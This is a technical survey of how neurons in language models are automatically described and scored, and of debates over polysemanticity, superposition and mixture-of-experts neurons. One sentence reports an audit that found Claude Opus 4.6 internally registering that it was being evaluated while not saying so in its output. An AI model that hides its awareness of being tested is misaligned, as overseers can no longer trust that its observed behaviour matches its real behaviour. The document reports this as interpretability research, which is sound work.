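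Most descriptions scored poorly. According to OpenAI's announcement, more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average score as 0.151. A low score can mean that the description is wrong, that no short description fits the neuron, or that GPT-4 made poor predictions from a good description. GPT-4's descriptions were at least part of the problem, since people wrote better ones. Scores also rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

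### Training the explainer

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These neurons are gated, so the team described each neuron's most positive and most negative activations separately. One neuron's most positive activations include some on the phrase "east coast", and its most negative ones occur in passages about places such as Portland and Puget Sound.

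Their most effective change was generating many descriptions and keeping the one with the highest score. For one neuron in the last layer, five candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The worst was about "technical information or official documentation", and the best listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". To make so much scoring affordable, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do the simulation. They also trained GPT-4o-mini on the highest-scoring descriptions, then had it write 25 candidates for each sign of each neuron's activation. The whole process cost about $0.046 per neuron.

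On 100 neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. But the expert wrote only about three candidates per neuron, and the simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions. When Choi and colleagues used a simulator without that training, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. Changing the simulator therefore affected the scores far more than whether a human or a machine wrote the descriptions, so the difference between 0.61 and the earlier 0.151 is a poor measure of how much descriptions improved. Picking the best of 25 candidates could also have inflated the scores through luck, but scores on fresh passages differed from the original scores by only 0.04 on average.

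Later work changed how descriptions are tested and written. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, replaced predicting exact activations with two simpler tasks for a judge model. In detection, the judge predicts which passages activate the unit. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the highlighted tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the unit. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, discuss MAIA, an agent that runs repeated experiments to test and revise its descriptions. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a neuron's activations into groups and describes each group, because a single description of them all tends to be vague.

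In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe whole residual stream vectors instead of neurons. They train one copy of a model to turn a vector into text and another to rebuild the vector from that text. They used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but didn't mention this in its output. Each description covers one token position in one text, so it can't replace an account of what a neuron does across many texts.

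### Three tests on a recent model

Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of the neurons. They then gave the descriptions to a judge model and had it do three kinds of tasks.

| Test | The judge's task | Result | Weakness that can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decide whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text | The description is too broad |
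| Simulation | Predict strong activations token by token | Recovers 73% of the restorable ablation damage | The description omits a rare context |
| Input synthesis | Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activations than any in a 10-billion-token corpus | The description omits all contexts but one |

Detection against random text is easy because random text seldom comes close to the description. Suppose a neuron fires only on violins, but its description is "musical instruments". On a test with 100 passages about violins and 100 random ones, two of which mention a piano, the judge gets 198 of 200 right, or 99%. If near misses about pianos, drums and flutes replace the random passages, the judge gets all 100 near misses wrong and its accuracy drops to 50%. The correct description, "violins", would score 100% on both tests.

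Even 95% accuracy may be too low for using a description to search a large collection. Suppose the neuron fires in 1,000 of a million passages, and the judge misjudges 5% of those passages and 5% of the rest. The judge will correctly identify 950 of the 1,000, but will also select 49,950 passages in which the neuron doesn't fire.

The simulation test measures how well a description accounts for a neuron's effect on the model's predictions. Ablating the neuron makes the predictions worse, and inserting activations simulated from the description repairs some of the damage. The 73% score is a share of the maximum repairable damage. If ablation added 10 units of error and at most 8 could be removed, a score of 73% would mean removing 5.84. Unlike correlation, the test gives more weight to simulation errors where the model depends more on the neuron. But a rare context contributes little to the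 total damage, so a description can omit it and still score well. For example, one neuron in Qwen has a common role involving Colorado and a rare one involving tornadoes, and a simulation based on "Colorado" alone might score almost as well as one based on both.

Input synthesis is good at exposing accidental correlations. If a neuron fires on applause but is described as firing on violins, because both appear in the same concert reviews, new text about a violin lesson shouldn't activate it strongly. The test doesn't reveal contexts that the description leaves out, because the judge needs only one good trigger. A strong result also doesn't mean that such activations occur in ordinary text, since text written for the test can combine cues that rarely appear together.

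### What the strongest activations leave out

A description can score perfectly on detection and still miss most of what a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron fires in 1,000 passages out of a million. Its activation is around 9 in the 400 passages about chess openings and around 4 in the other 600, which are about tennis serves. An explainer given the 20 passages with the highest activations would receive only chess passages and produce the description "chess openings".

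The detection test uses the 50 strongest passages from a new sample and 50 random ones. The strongest are all about chess, and the random ones almost certainly involve neither game, so the judge scores 100%. But the description covers only 400 of the 1,000 passages in which the neuron fires, a recall of 40%. Its precision is 100% if the neuron fires on every chess opening. (Here the description is the prediction and the neuron's firing is the truth, whereas for a probe the neuron makes the prediction and the label is the truth.) The tennis passages that the description misses account for 40% of the total activation, or 2,400 of 6,000 units.

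In real neurons, a second context can be easy to miss even among fairly strong activations. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, found a neuron in GPT-2 small for which examples of a common behaviour outnumbered those of a rare one by almost 50 to 1. Someone who read 20 randomly chosen examples would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none of the rare kind.

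To find such cases, Foote collected up to 100 examples per neuron that activated it to at least 75% of its maximum, and grouped them by what had caused the neuron to fire. The method multiplies each entry of the neuron's input by the matching input weight, and keeps the products separate instead of adding them up. With input weights of (1, 1), the inputs (3, 0) and (0, 3) both give a sum of 3, but their products point in different directions, so they go into different groups. This would help with problems like the tornado one, but a 75% cutoff would still exclude every tennis passage in the invented example.

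Tigges and colleagues argue for concentrating on strong activations because these have most of the effect on the model. They put the important ranges above a neuron's 97th percentile and below its 3rd, which covers much more than the handful of passages an explainer usually reads. Out of a billion activations, the top 3% is 30 million, and the 20 strongest could all come from one unusual kind of text.

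The choice of corpus also matters, because a description that works on ordinary web text could fail on strange inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replied to Tigges and colleagues that interpretability is most needed when a model behaves unexpectedly, so descriptions should be tested on strange inputs too. Suggested inputs include gibberish, jailbreak prompts, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

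### Precision, causal effect and vague wording

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the GPT-2 XL descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit each description, put them in sentences, and checked whether the neuron fired. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether that text fitted the description. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. For example, the neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

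The original score missed these errors because it used only five passages with top activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The description's precision is 0.5 if the two years are tested equally often. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages does, so the description will almost always get a perfect score.

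The recall figure may understate how good the descriptions are, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, and many weak activations have little effect on a model. Weak activations can't explain the low precision, however, because the precision errors are cases where the neuron didn't fire at all on text that fitted its description.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that the model uses. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer "2024". If a set of neurons represents the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". The researchers made such swaps in tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons chosen because their real activations tracked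 the relevant words had a much larger effect.

No single neuron changed the answer in any task, but this is weak evidence against the descriptions, since a neuron can respond to years without carrying enough information to determine which year comes next. The comparison between sets of neurons of the same size is stronger evidence against them, because the descriptions failed to pick out neurons that mattered.

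Newer descriptions seem more useful for finding neurons. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using automated descriptions, top-activating passages and J-lens readouts. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Because Shone and Dunlap combined three sources, it is hard to know how much the descriptions contributed.

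Some descriptions are too vague to test properly. Huang and colleagues ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. The answer determines whether a neuron that ignores question marks fits the description. More than 30% of the GPT-2 XL descriptions contain the phrase "related to", which is similarly vague. Huang and colleagues suggest writing descriptions in a programming language instead. That would suit a neuron that fires on the letters "ab", but it is harder to see how a short program could define sarcasm. For such cases, a list of examples that do and don't count would remove much of the ambiguity.

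### Checking the score itself

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scores used to judge neuron descriptions. They started with labels that matched a neuron well, then altered them in two ways. Deleting a random half of the positive labels simulates a description that is too narrow, such as "dogs" for a neuron that fires on all pets. Adding an equal number of random positive labels simulates one that is too broad, such as "animals". A good score should fall in both cases. They ran the tests on neurons in vision and language models and counted how often each score fell by more than 0.001.

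| Score | Fell after deleting labels | Fell after adding labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation on an unbiased sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation on half top, half random examples | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Correlation does well, but it does much worse on the mixture of top and random examples that Bills and colleagues used. If people see only a neuron's strongest examples and judge whether a description fits them, the test is equivalent to measuring recall on those examples, so it can't detect a description that is too broad.

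Of the 18 scores that Oikarinen and colleagues compared, five passed both tests: correlation, F1, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of examples where the neuron fires and the description fits, divided by the number where either is true). Ordinary accuracy failed because most neurons fire rarely. If a neuron fires on 10 of 10,000 passages and a description fits those 10 plus 10 others, accuracy is still 99.9%, but F1 falls from 1 to 0.67.

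They also tested the scores on neurons whose function was already known, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. A good score should rate correct descriptions above incorrect ones, and a perfect result was 1. Correlation got 0.88 when it was computed on an unbiased sample and 0.66 when it was computed on the mixture of top and random examples.

Passing these tests isn't enough, because a score also depends on the examples used. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 will probably contain no firings. Researchers can oversample passages with strong activations to get enough cases, as long as they reduce each passage's weight in proportion to how much they oversampled its activation range.

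### A procedure for describing a neuron

1. Sample passages from the whole activation range, with positive and negative activations kept apart. Include several kinds of text, and group the passages by what caused the neuron to fire. For the invented chess neuron, this would bring in the tennis passages.
2. Describe the input and the output separately. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might promote a capital letter or help count sentences. A lens can help distinguish these, provided that researchers check the sign of the activation.
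3. Write down borderline cases that the description includes or excludes, then test it on new passages. These should include near misses, such as chess endgames, as well as passages chosen only because the neuron fires on them.
4. Choose an activation threshold before testing, and report false positives and misses separately. "Chess openings: precision 100%, recall 40%, threshold 3" is more informative than an accuracy of 100% against random text.

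## Deciding whether one function per neuron is enough

A short description of a neuron can be correct only if what the neuron does can be described briefly. For several years, most interpretability researchers doubted that this was true of many neurons, but in late 2026 several studies argued that neurons are interpretable. These studies count different things in different models, so their figures can't be compared without checking how each study defines what it counts.

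### The case against single labels

The theoretical argument is about storage. Text can have far more features (being in French, say, or mentioning a bridge) than a layer has neurons, but only a few of them are present at a time. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer dimensions and then rebuild the list:

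x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x has one entry per feature, W maps x into the smaller space, Wᵀ maps it back, and b is a learned bias. With five features and two dimensions, the network can assign the features five evenly spaced directions, like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions then have a cosine of 0.31, and all other pairs have a cosine of −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, WᵀWx is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). Adding a bias of −0.31 and applying the ReLU sets every entry except the first to zero, leaving (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). The scheme fails when certain features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both present, the output is (0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0), which wrongly indicates feature 2 and misses features 1 and 3.

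If each of the five features is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only 0.1% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is present half the time. Packing features together is therefore worthwhile when they are rare, and most things a text can mention are rare.

If we treat the two dimensions as neurons, the first neuron's values for the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so it responds to all of them. The features' meanings don't determine these values, since any feature could have taken any corner of the pentagon. This arbitrariness is the main problem for labeling neurons. A neuron can respond to five related features and still have a function that someone can describe, but not if the features share the neuron only because they rarely occur together.

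Gurnee and colleagues found signs of both packed and dedicated neurons using sparse probes on the Pythia models. The packing was mostly in early layers, where neurons like the three for "social security" each respond to many unrelated phrases. Toy models that pack features tend to have large input weights and negative biases, and the weights in the first quarter of Pythia's feed-forward layers suggest much more packing than those in the rest. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to one broad property, such as a passage being Python code. They thought their methods could not firmly establish that a neuron was monosemantic, and no finite sample of text could rule out every other trigger. In larger models, some features gained a dedicated neuron, some split into finer features, and others stayed the same or changed without a clear pattern.

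*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition requires more features than dimensions, so a neuron having several triggers doesn't by itself prove it. For example, if two neurons store two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, even though there are as many dimensions as features and a rotation would separate them.

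Bricken and colleagues concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders. But Bushnaq estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream usually made the model predict only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute.

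Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still defend the older view in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They describe neurons as polysemantic and add that each activation contributes to several features in a way that depends on the context.

### Cammarata rereads the evidence

Cammarata now rejects a view he helped to establish. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, in which the network stored the car feature in an unlikely combination of neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit with the right shape. He also reinterprets the best-known polysemantic neuron, which responded to both cats and cars.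 According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he argues that the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

Cammarata's retraining experiments are stronger evidence than the rereadings. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were interpretable. When he added newer architectural components, without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which larger versions divided into neurons for particular cars. If a shortage of neurons caused networks to pack unrelated things into one neuron, the small versions should have done so, but they did not.

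This result comes from one family of image classifiers, and other vision work provides evidence against it. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) in AlexNet, another early image classifier. It concludes that the neurons give explanations that are less complete and harder to understand. AlexNet may have a similar architectural problem to InceptionV1. Retraining it with newer components and repeating the comparison would test this.

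Cammarata's rough count, from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, treats each neuron's two poles (positive and negative activation) separately. About 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related functions. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Earlier audits found neurons much less interpretable. The median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and Bills and colleagues' project, on which Cammarata worked, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

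Even taken at face value, Cammarata's 90% figure is for poles, not whole neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main function in 81% of neurons. A neuron with one clear function at each pole still has two functions. On this count, the natural unit to label is therefore one sign of a neuron.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron adds triggers next to its old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" had nothing in common.

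### Strong activations and modes

Tigges and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for three results that would have made neurons a poor unit of analysis. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role in a computation, they might activate strongly on inputs that no short description could cover, or their descriptions might be too loose to predict when they fire. The researchers checked the third with their detection, simulation and input-synthesis tests.

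They first argue that most activations hardly matter, since zeroing all but the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. That rise may be more serious than it sounds, because the effect of a change in loss depends on the starting loss. Bushnaq made this point about autoencoders, where going from a loss of 1.5 to 2.0 is far worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0. The same conversion of loss to compute gives a rough estimate here. On the scaling curve that DeepMind fitted for its Chinchilla model, the part of the loss above a floor of 1.69 shrinks roughly as compute to the power −0.154. If the loss starts at 2.0, a 2.9% rise takes it to 2.058 and increases the part above the floor from 0.31 to 0.368. A model trained with about a third of the compute would have the same loss. The starting value is invented, and the curve may fit Qwen badly.

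When a neuron activated strongly, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove it in that context and which later components used its output. They grouped contexts with similar connections into modes, so two passages about different subjects can belong to the same mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect on the model. The rest had a few modes, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

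A mode is a better unit than a topic because it includes the neuron's role in the computation. But measuring a mode by its share of the average effect can understate the importance of a rare one, such as the Colorado neuron's response to tornadoes.

### What the "John" neuron counts as

Shone and Dunlap count a neuron's functions by how many unrelated concepts it adds to the residual stream at once, rather than by how many kinds of text activate it. They found two such concepts in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

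The "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows that the two counts can differ. If its activation is −5 on a prompt about John the Ripper and −3 on a prompt about the fourth Gospel, and its output vector is w, it adds −5w and −3w respectively. Both point in the same direction and raise the score of "John", so two kinds of trigger produce one written concept. The neuron would fail the output test only if −w raised the scores of unrelated concepts, such as "John" and "oxygen".

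This test is easier to pass than the input test because a neuron can fire for many reasons but has only one output vector, which it can add or subtract. Having one output vector per neuron doesn't guarantee the low figure, though. In the pentagon, a single neuron contributes to all five features, and a network that stored features this way would have many output vectors that promote unrelated words. The low figure is based on a count of cases rather than neurons, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give a number comparable to Cammarata's 90%.

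The answer also depends on the J-lens, the tool that translates output vectors into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of the token positions averaged in the J-lens contribute very noisy gradients. They propose a version that groups a layer's activations into clusters and fits a separate matrix to each. In practice, this version discards the clusters that give poor readouts, and it also filters out spurious words. A noisy lens might add a meaningless second concept to the list, or fail to show a real one that has no single word for it.

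Shone and Dunlap also tested the older concern that the same vector means different things in different layers. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of them. If a vector that means "John" in layer 28 also means "John" several layers earlier, researchers can compare neurons from different layers and add up their contributions. In a companion study, Shone and Dunlap steered models with neurons' output vectors, which worked about as well as vectors trained for the purpose. This would be surprising if the outputs were arbitrary mixtures.

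Neurons may be readable even if superposition is real, because the superposition could be elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, for networks near full capacity. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved, and that the residual stream needs it much more. The sizes in Qwen3-8B support the last point, since its 442,368 neurons all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Their output vectors have to overlap even if each neuron has only one function. Linsefors also cites a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into separate parts, which produced fewer active parts in the feed-forward layers than there are neurons.

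Overlap in the residual stream causes a different problem. If one neuron's output vector happens to lie partly along another's input weights, the two have a nonzero connecting weight. Turner and colleagues call this weight an interference weight if it is useless or harmful to the model's behaviour. They note that two units may have a large connecting weight but never be active together on real text. Correct labels for individual neurons would therefore not be enough to show how the neurons work together.

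### Are neurons inside experts cleaner?

Herbst and colleagues tested whether neurons in mixture-of-experts models correspond more closely to single concepts than neurons in dense models do. They trained sparse probes on 12 models to detect 58 concepts from parts of speech, LaTeX, computer code and ordinary text. Probes that used a single neuron often came close to a perfect F1 score in experts but scored much lower in dense models, where using more neurons improved the score.

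For each concept, Herbst and colleagues probed every layer of a dense model and every expert of a mixture-of-experts model, then reported the best result from each. This search favors experts because there are more of them to choose from. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts, or 6,144 candidates, while a dense model has a few dozen layers.

Picking the best-scoring expert or layer also favors experts, because each expert is tested on fewer tokens and chance can raise its score more. Herbst and colleagues collected 5,000 tokens per concept, half of them positive, and scored each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would receive about one in sixteen, or roughly 310 tokens, with a quarter of these, about 78, used for testing. If the best neurons in 20 experts were all right 90% of the time, the highest score on 78 tokens would typically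 be about 96%. For 20 equally good dense layers, each tested on 1,250 tokens, it would be about 92%. Testing on held-out tokens doesn't remove this bias if the same tokens are used to pick the best expert.

The filter can also undo the balance between positives and negatives. If 95% of the tokens that reach an expert are positive, a probe that always predicts positive has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.97. On balanced tokens, the same probe scores 0.67. A search for the best expert will tend to pick experts like this, whose high scores come from the router. Reporting the always-positive score next to each result would show how much of the gap between experts and dense layers comes from this imbalance.

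Finally, positives that the router sends only to other experts don't count as misses. If an expert receives 300 of the 2,500 positives and its neuron fires on exactly those, the neuron's F1 is 1 on the tokens the expert receives, but over all the tokens its recall is 12% and its F1 is 0.21.

Scoring a neuron only on the tokens routed to its expert is reasonable when the goal is to label it, because the neuron has no effect on other tokens. The filtered score is less suitable for showing that sparse routing makes neurons themselves more selective, because the selectivity may come from the router.

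inneratom-ai looked at this directly. Expert neurons seemed unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only on the tokens that the router had sent them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's sorting with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar vectors, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the cleanness in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. The same may not hold for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

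Herbst and colleagues also compared OLMoE-1B-7B with the dense OLMo-7B. OLMoE scored higher even though OLMo uses seven times as many parameters on each token, so a larger size doesn't explain OLMoE's advantage. But the two models differ in their training data, and the search still covers 1,024 experts in OLMoE and 32 layers in OLMo. They then compared two mixture-of-experts models. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%. Sparser routing again means more candidates and fewer test tokens per expert, so the biases would produce the same trend.

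The one-neuron probes select the best neuron for each of 58 concepts, so even perfect scores would identify at most 58 of the model's millions of neurons. The probes show that experts contain some neurons dedicated to these concepts, but not that a typical expert neuron has only one function.

### Larger models use more neurons at once

The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues comes from one model. A study by inneratom-ai extended it to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. In every dense family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token but a larger number of them.

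| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

More layers explain only part of this increase. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and the largest has 62, but the number kept per layer also rises, from about 780 to about 4,600.

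inneratom-ai also corrected the original figure. Tigges and colleagues left all 512 neurons of the shared expert untouched, so the model kept 832 of 4,608 active neurons in each layer, or 18%, rather than 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the 2.9% limit.

None of this contradicts the claim that each neuron has one main function, because sparsity is a separate property. 286,000 neurons could each have a good label, but a complete account of one token would then list 286,000 labels, and most of the interesting questions would be about how those functions combine. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study that will test the 90% figure.

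Other critics object more to what people conclude from Cammarata's essay than to its count of neuron functions. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* quotes three of them. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall outlook much. Cammarata concedes that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

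Combinations of neurons could matter a great deal even if each neuron has only one function. Fifty neurons for countries and twenty for kinds of fact, such as capitals and currencies, can form 1,000 pairs. Labelling the 70 neurons is manageable, but it doesn't show which pairs the model handles correctly.

### The cruxes, and what would settle them

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as one concept. The invented neuron that fires on chess openings and tennis serves seems to have two functions, but "the start of play" describes both. A clever enough analyst can find a link between almost any two contexts, so a high share of neurons with "one main job" may partly reflect the analyst's ingenuity. Cammarata describes a real neuron for the Titanic that appeared to have unrelated jobs, but in many of them it was detecting that the word "boat" came next. That explanation can be tested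 by checking the next word. "The start of play" can also be tested, because a neuron with that function should fire on kick-offs too.

Researchers could test how forgiving the judges are by making fake neurons, each combining half the contexts of one real neuron with half those of another. Judges would then rate real and fake neurons without knowing which is which. Finding one main job in 90% of the real neurons would be good evidence if judges found one in only 5% of the fakes, but weak evidence if they found one in 70% of them.

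Superposition and recursive generalization also make different predictions about training. Under superposition, triggers share a neuron only because they rarely coincide. Many other arrangements would work as well, so a model trained from a different random start should pair different triggers. Under recursive generalization, triggers share a neuron because one grew out of the other, so similar pairings should recur across models, and copies of a model saved during training should show each new trigger appearing beside an old one. In the earlier comparison of five GPT-2 models, only about 1% of neurons had close counterparts. This could be because the packing is arbitrary, or because the models divided the same family of related concepts at different points.

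A separate dispute is whether to count weak activations. Cammarata says that counting them mostly adds topics related to a neuron's main one, such as stories of other voyages for the Titanic neuron. He reports, from small samples, that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations are counted. But weak activations can matter together even when none matters alone. Suppose the 3,776 expert neurons that Tigges and colleagues silenced each had an activation of 0.05, with output vectors of length 1 in random directions. Their sum would have a length of about 0.05 × √3,776 ≈ 3.1, about the same as the output of one neuron with an activation of 3. If there is still superposition in the neurons, it is likely to be in the weak activations.

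To test whether one function per neuron is enough, researchers could replace weak activations with weak activations from unrelated texts, which keeps their usual size but destroys any information in them. Setting them to zero and measuring average loss can't settle the question. Researchers should measure the damage separately on arithmetic, rare facts, long reasoning and the strange inputs that testingthewaters proposed. For a single neuron, they can silence it only in its secondary context and test the model on texts where that context occurs. For example, silencing the Colorado neuron in passages about tornadoes would show whether its activations there affect the model's output.

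The remaining question is whether to read a neuron's function from its input or its output. The two sides make conflicting predictions that researchers can test. If Shone and Dunlap are right, ablating the "John" neuron should make "John" less likely on prompts about both the password cracker and the Gospel, and change little else. If Turner and colleagues are right that a neuron's contribution depends on context, the side effects should differ between the two sets of prompts. For example, ablation might also make "Luke" and "Mark" less likely on the Gospel prompts, and "password" less likely on the others. Repeating this for a random sample of neurons, and measuring the change in all later predictions rather than only the lens's top words, would show how often one output label is enough.

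Even with a clean result, some uses would still require input labels. Someone who wants the model to stop saying "John" can adjust this neuron without knowing why it fires, but someone using it to detect password cracking needs to know which inputs activate it. If the model processes nine passages about the Gospel of John for every one about the password cracker John the Ripper, and the neuron fires equally often on both kinds, nine out of ten detections will be false alarms.

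## Grouping neurons into experts and testing the groups

Even a small model has tens of thousands of neurons, so labelling them one at a time gives a very long list. If neurons with similar functions are grouped in experts, researchers could describe a layer with 16 labels instead of 3,072. Zhang and colleagues looked for such groupings in Switch Transformer, which has built-in experts, and in T5, whose neurons they first had to divide into experts.

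### Splitting a dense model without changing it

They used a method called MoEfication, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, had developed to make dense models run faster. It relies on the fact that a feed-forward layer's output is a sum with one term per neuron. Suppose four neurons add (0, 4), (1, 0), (2, 2) and (0, −1), for a total of (3, 5). If the first and third neurons form one expert and the other two form another, the experts add (2, 6) and (1, −1), which is still (3, 5). In matrix terms, the method reorders the activations a with a permutation matrix P and reorders the output vectors W to match:

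(aP)(PᵀW) = aW

The equation holds for any grouping, so it doesn't determine which neurons belong together. *MoEfication* tries two ways to choose. One clusters neurons with similar input weights into groups of equal size. The other computes a co-activation for each pair of neurons by multiplying their activations on every input where both fire and adding up the products. If neuron A has activations of 2, 0 and 3 on three inputs, B has 1, 0 and 2, and C has 0, 4 and 0, then A and B have a co-activation of 2 + 6 = 8, and C has none with either. An algorithm then divides the neurons into equal groups while keeping the total co-activation between neurons in different groups as low as possible, so A and B would probably end up together.

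To save computation, a converted model runs only some of its experts on each input. A small trained router predicts the total activation of each expert, and the model runs the experts with the highest predicted totals. The output stays close to the original because T5 uses ReLU, which leaves most neurons at zero. In a fine-tuned T5-Large, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons. The table gives accuracy when the model runs 20% of its neurons, grouped into experts of 32.

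| Grouping | How the model picks experts | Film reviews (SST-2) | Inference (MNLI) | Reading comprehension (RACE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, all neurons run | – | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Random | Actual activations | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| Random | Trained router | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Similar input weights | Actual activations | 95.5 | 88.8 | 80.9 |
| Similar input weights | Trained router | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
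| Co-activation | Actual activations | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
| Co-activation | Trained router | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |

*MoEfication* concludes that feed-forward layers are naturally mixtures of experts. This is less convincing because random groups also do well. With a trained router, co-activation groups beat random ones by 1.3 to 4.0 points, and only that difference is evidence about the grouping. The rest of the performance comes from sparsity. On an average film review input, about 2.5% of T5-Large's neurons fire, or roughly 102 of the 4,096 in a layer. If these were scattered at random over 128 groups, the 26 groups with the most active neurons would still hold about 56% of them.

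Some experts in the converted models also ran on almost all inputs. When the router in T5-Small could pick only a fifth of the experts, a few ran on more than 80% of film-review inputs, while others ran on fewer than 10%. The rarely used experts received inputs that resembled one another, but the frequently used experts did not, so the frequently used ones probably do something useful for most inputs.

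Models that don't use ReLU must first be converted to it. BERT uses GELU, which gives small nonzero values for negative inputs, so the researchers replaced it with ReLU and trained the model for 400 more steps. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.5% to 93.1%. But the resulting groups belong to the retrained model, which differs slightly from the model people wanted to understand.

### Counting functional experts

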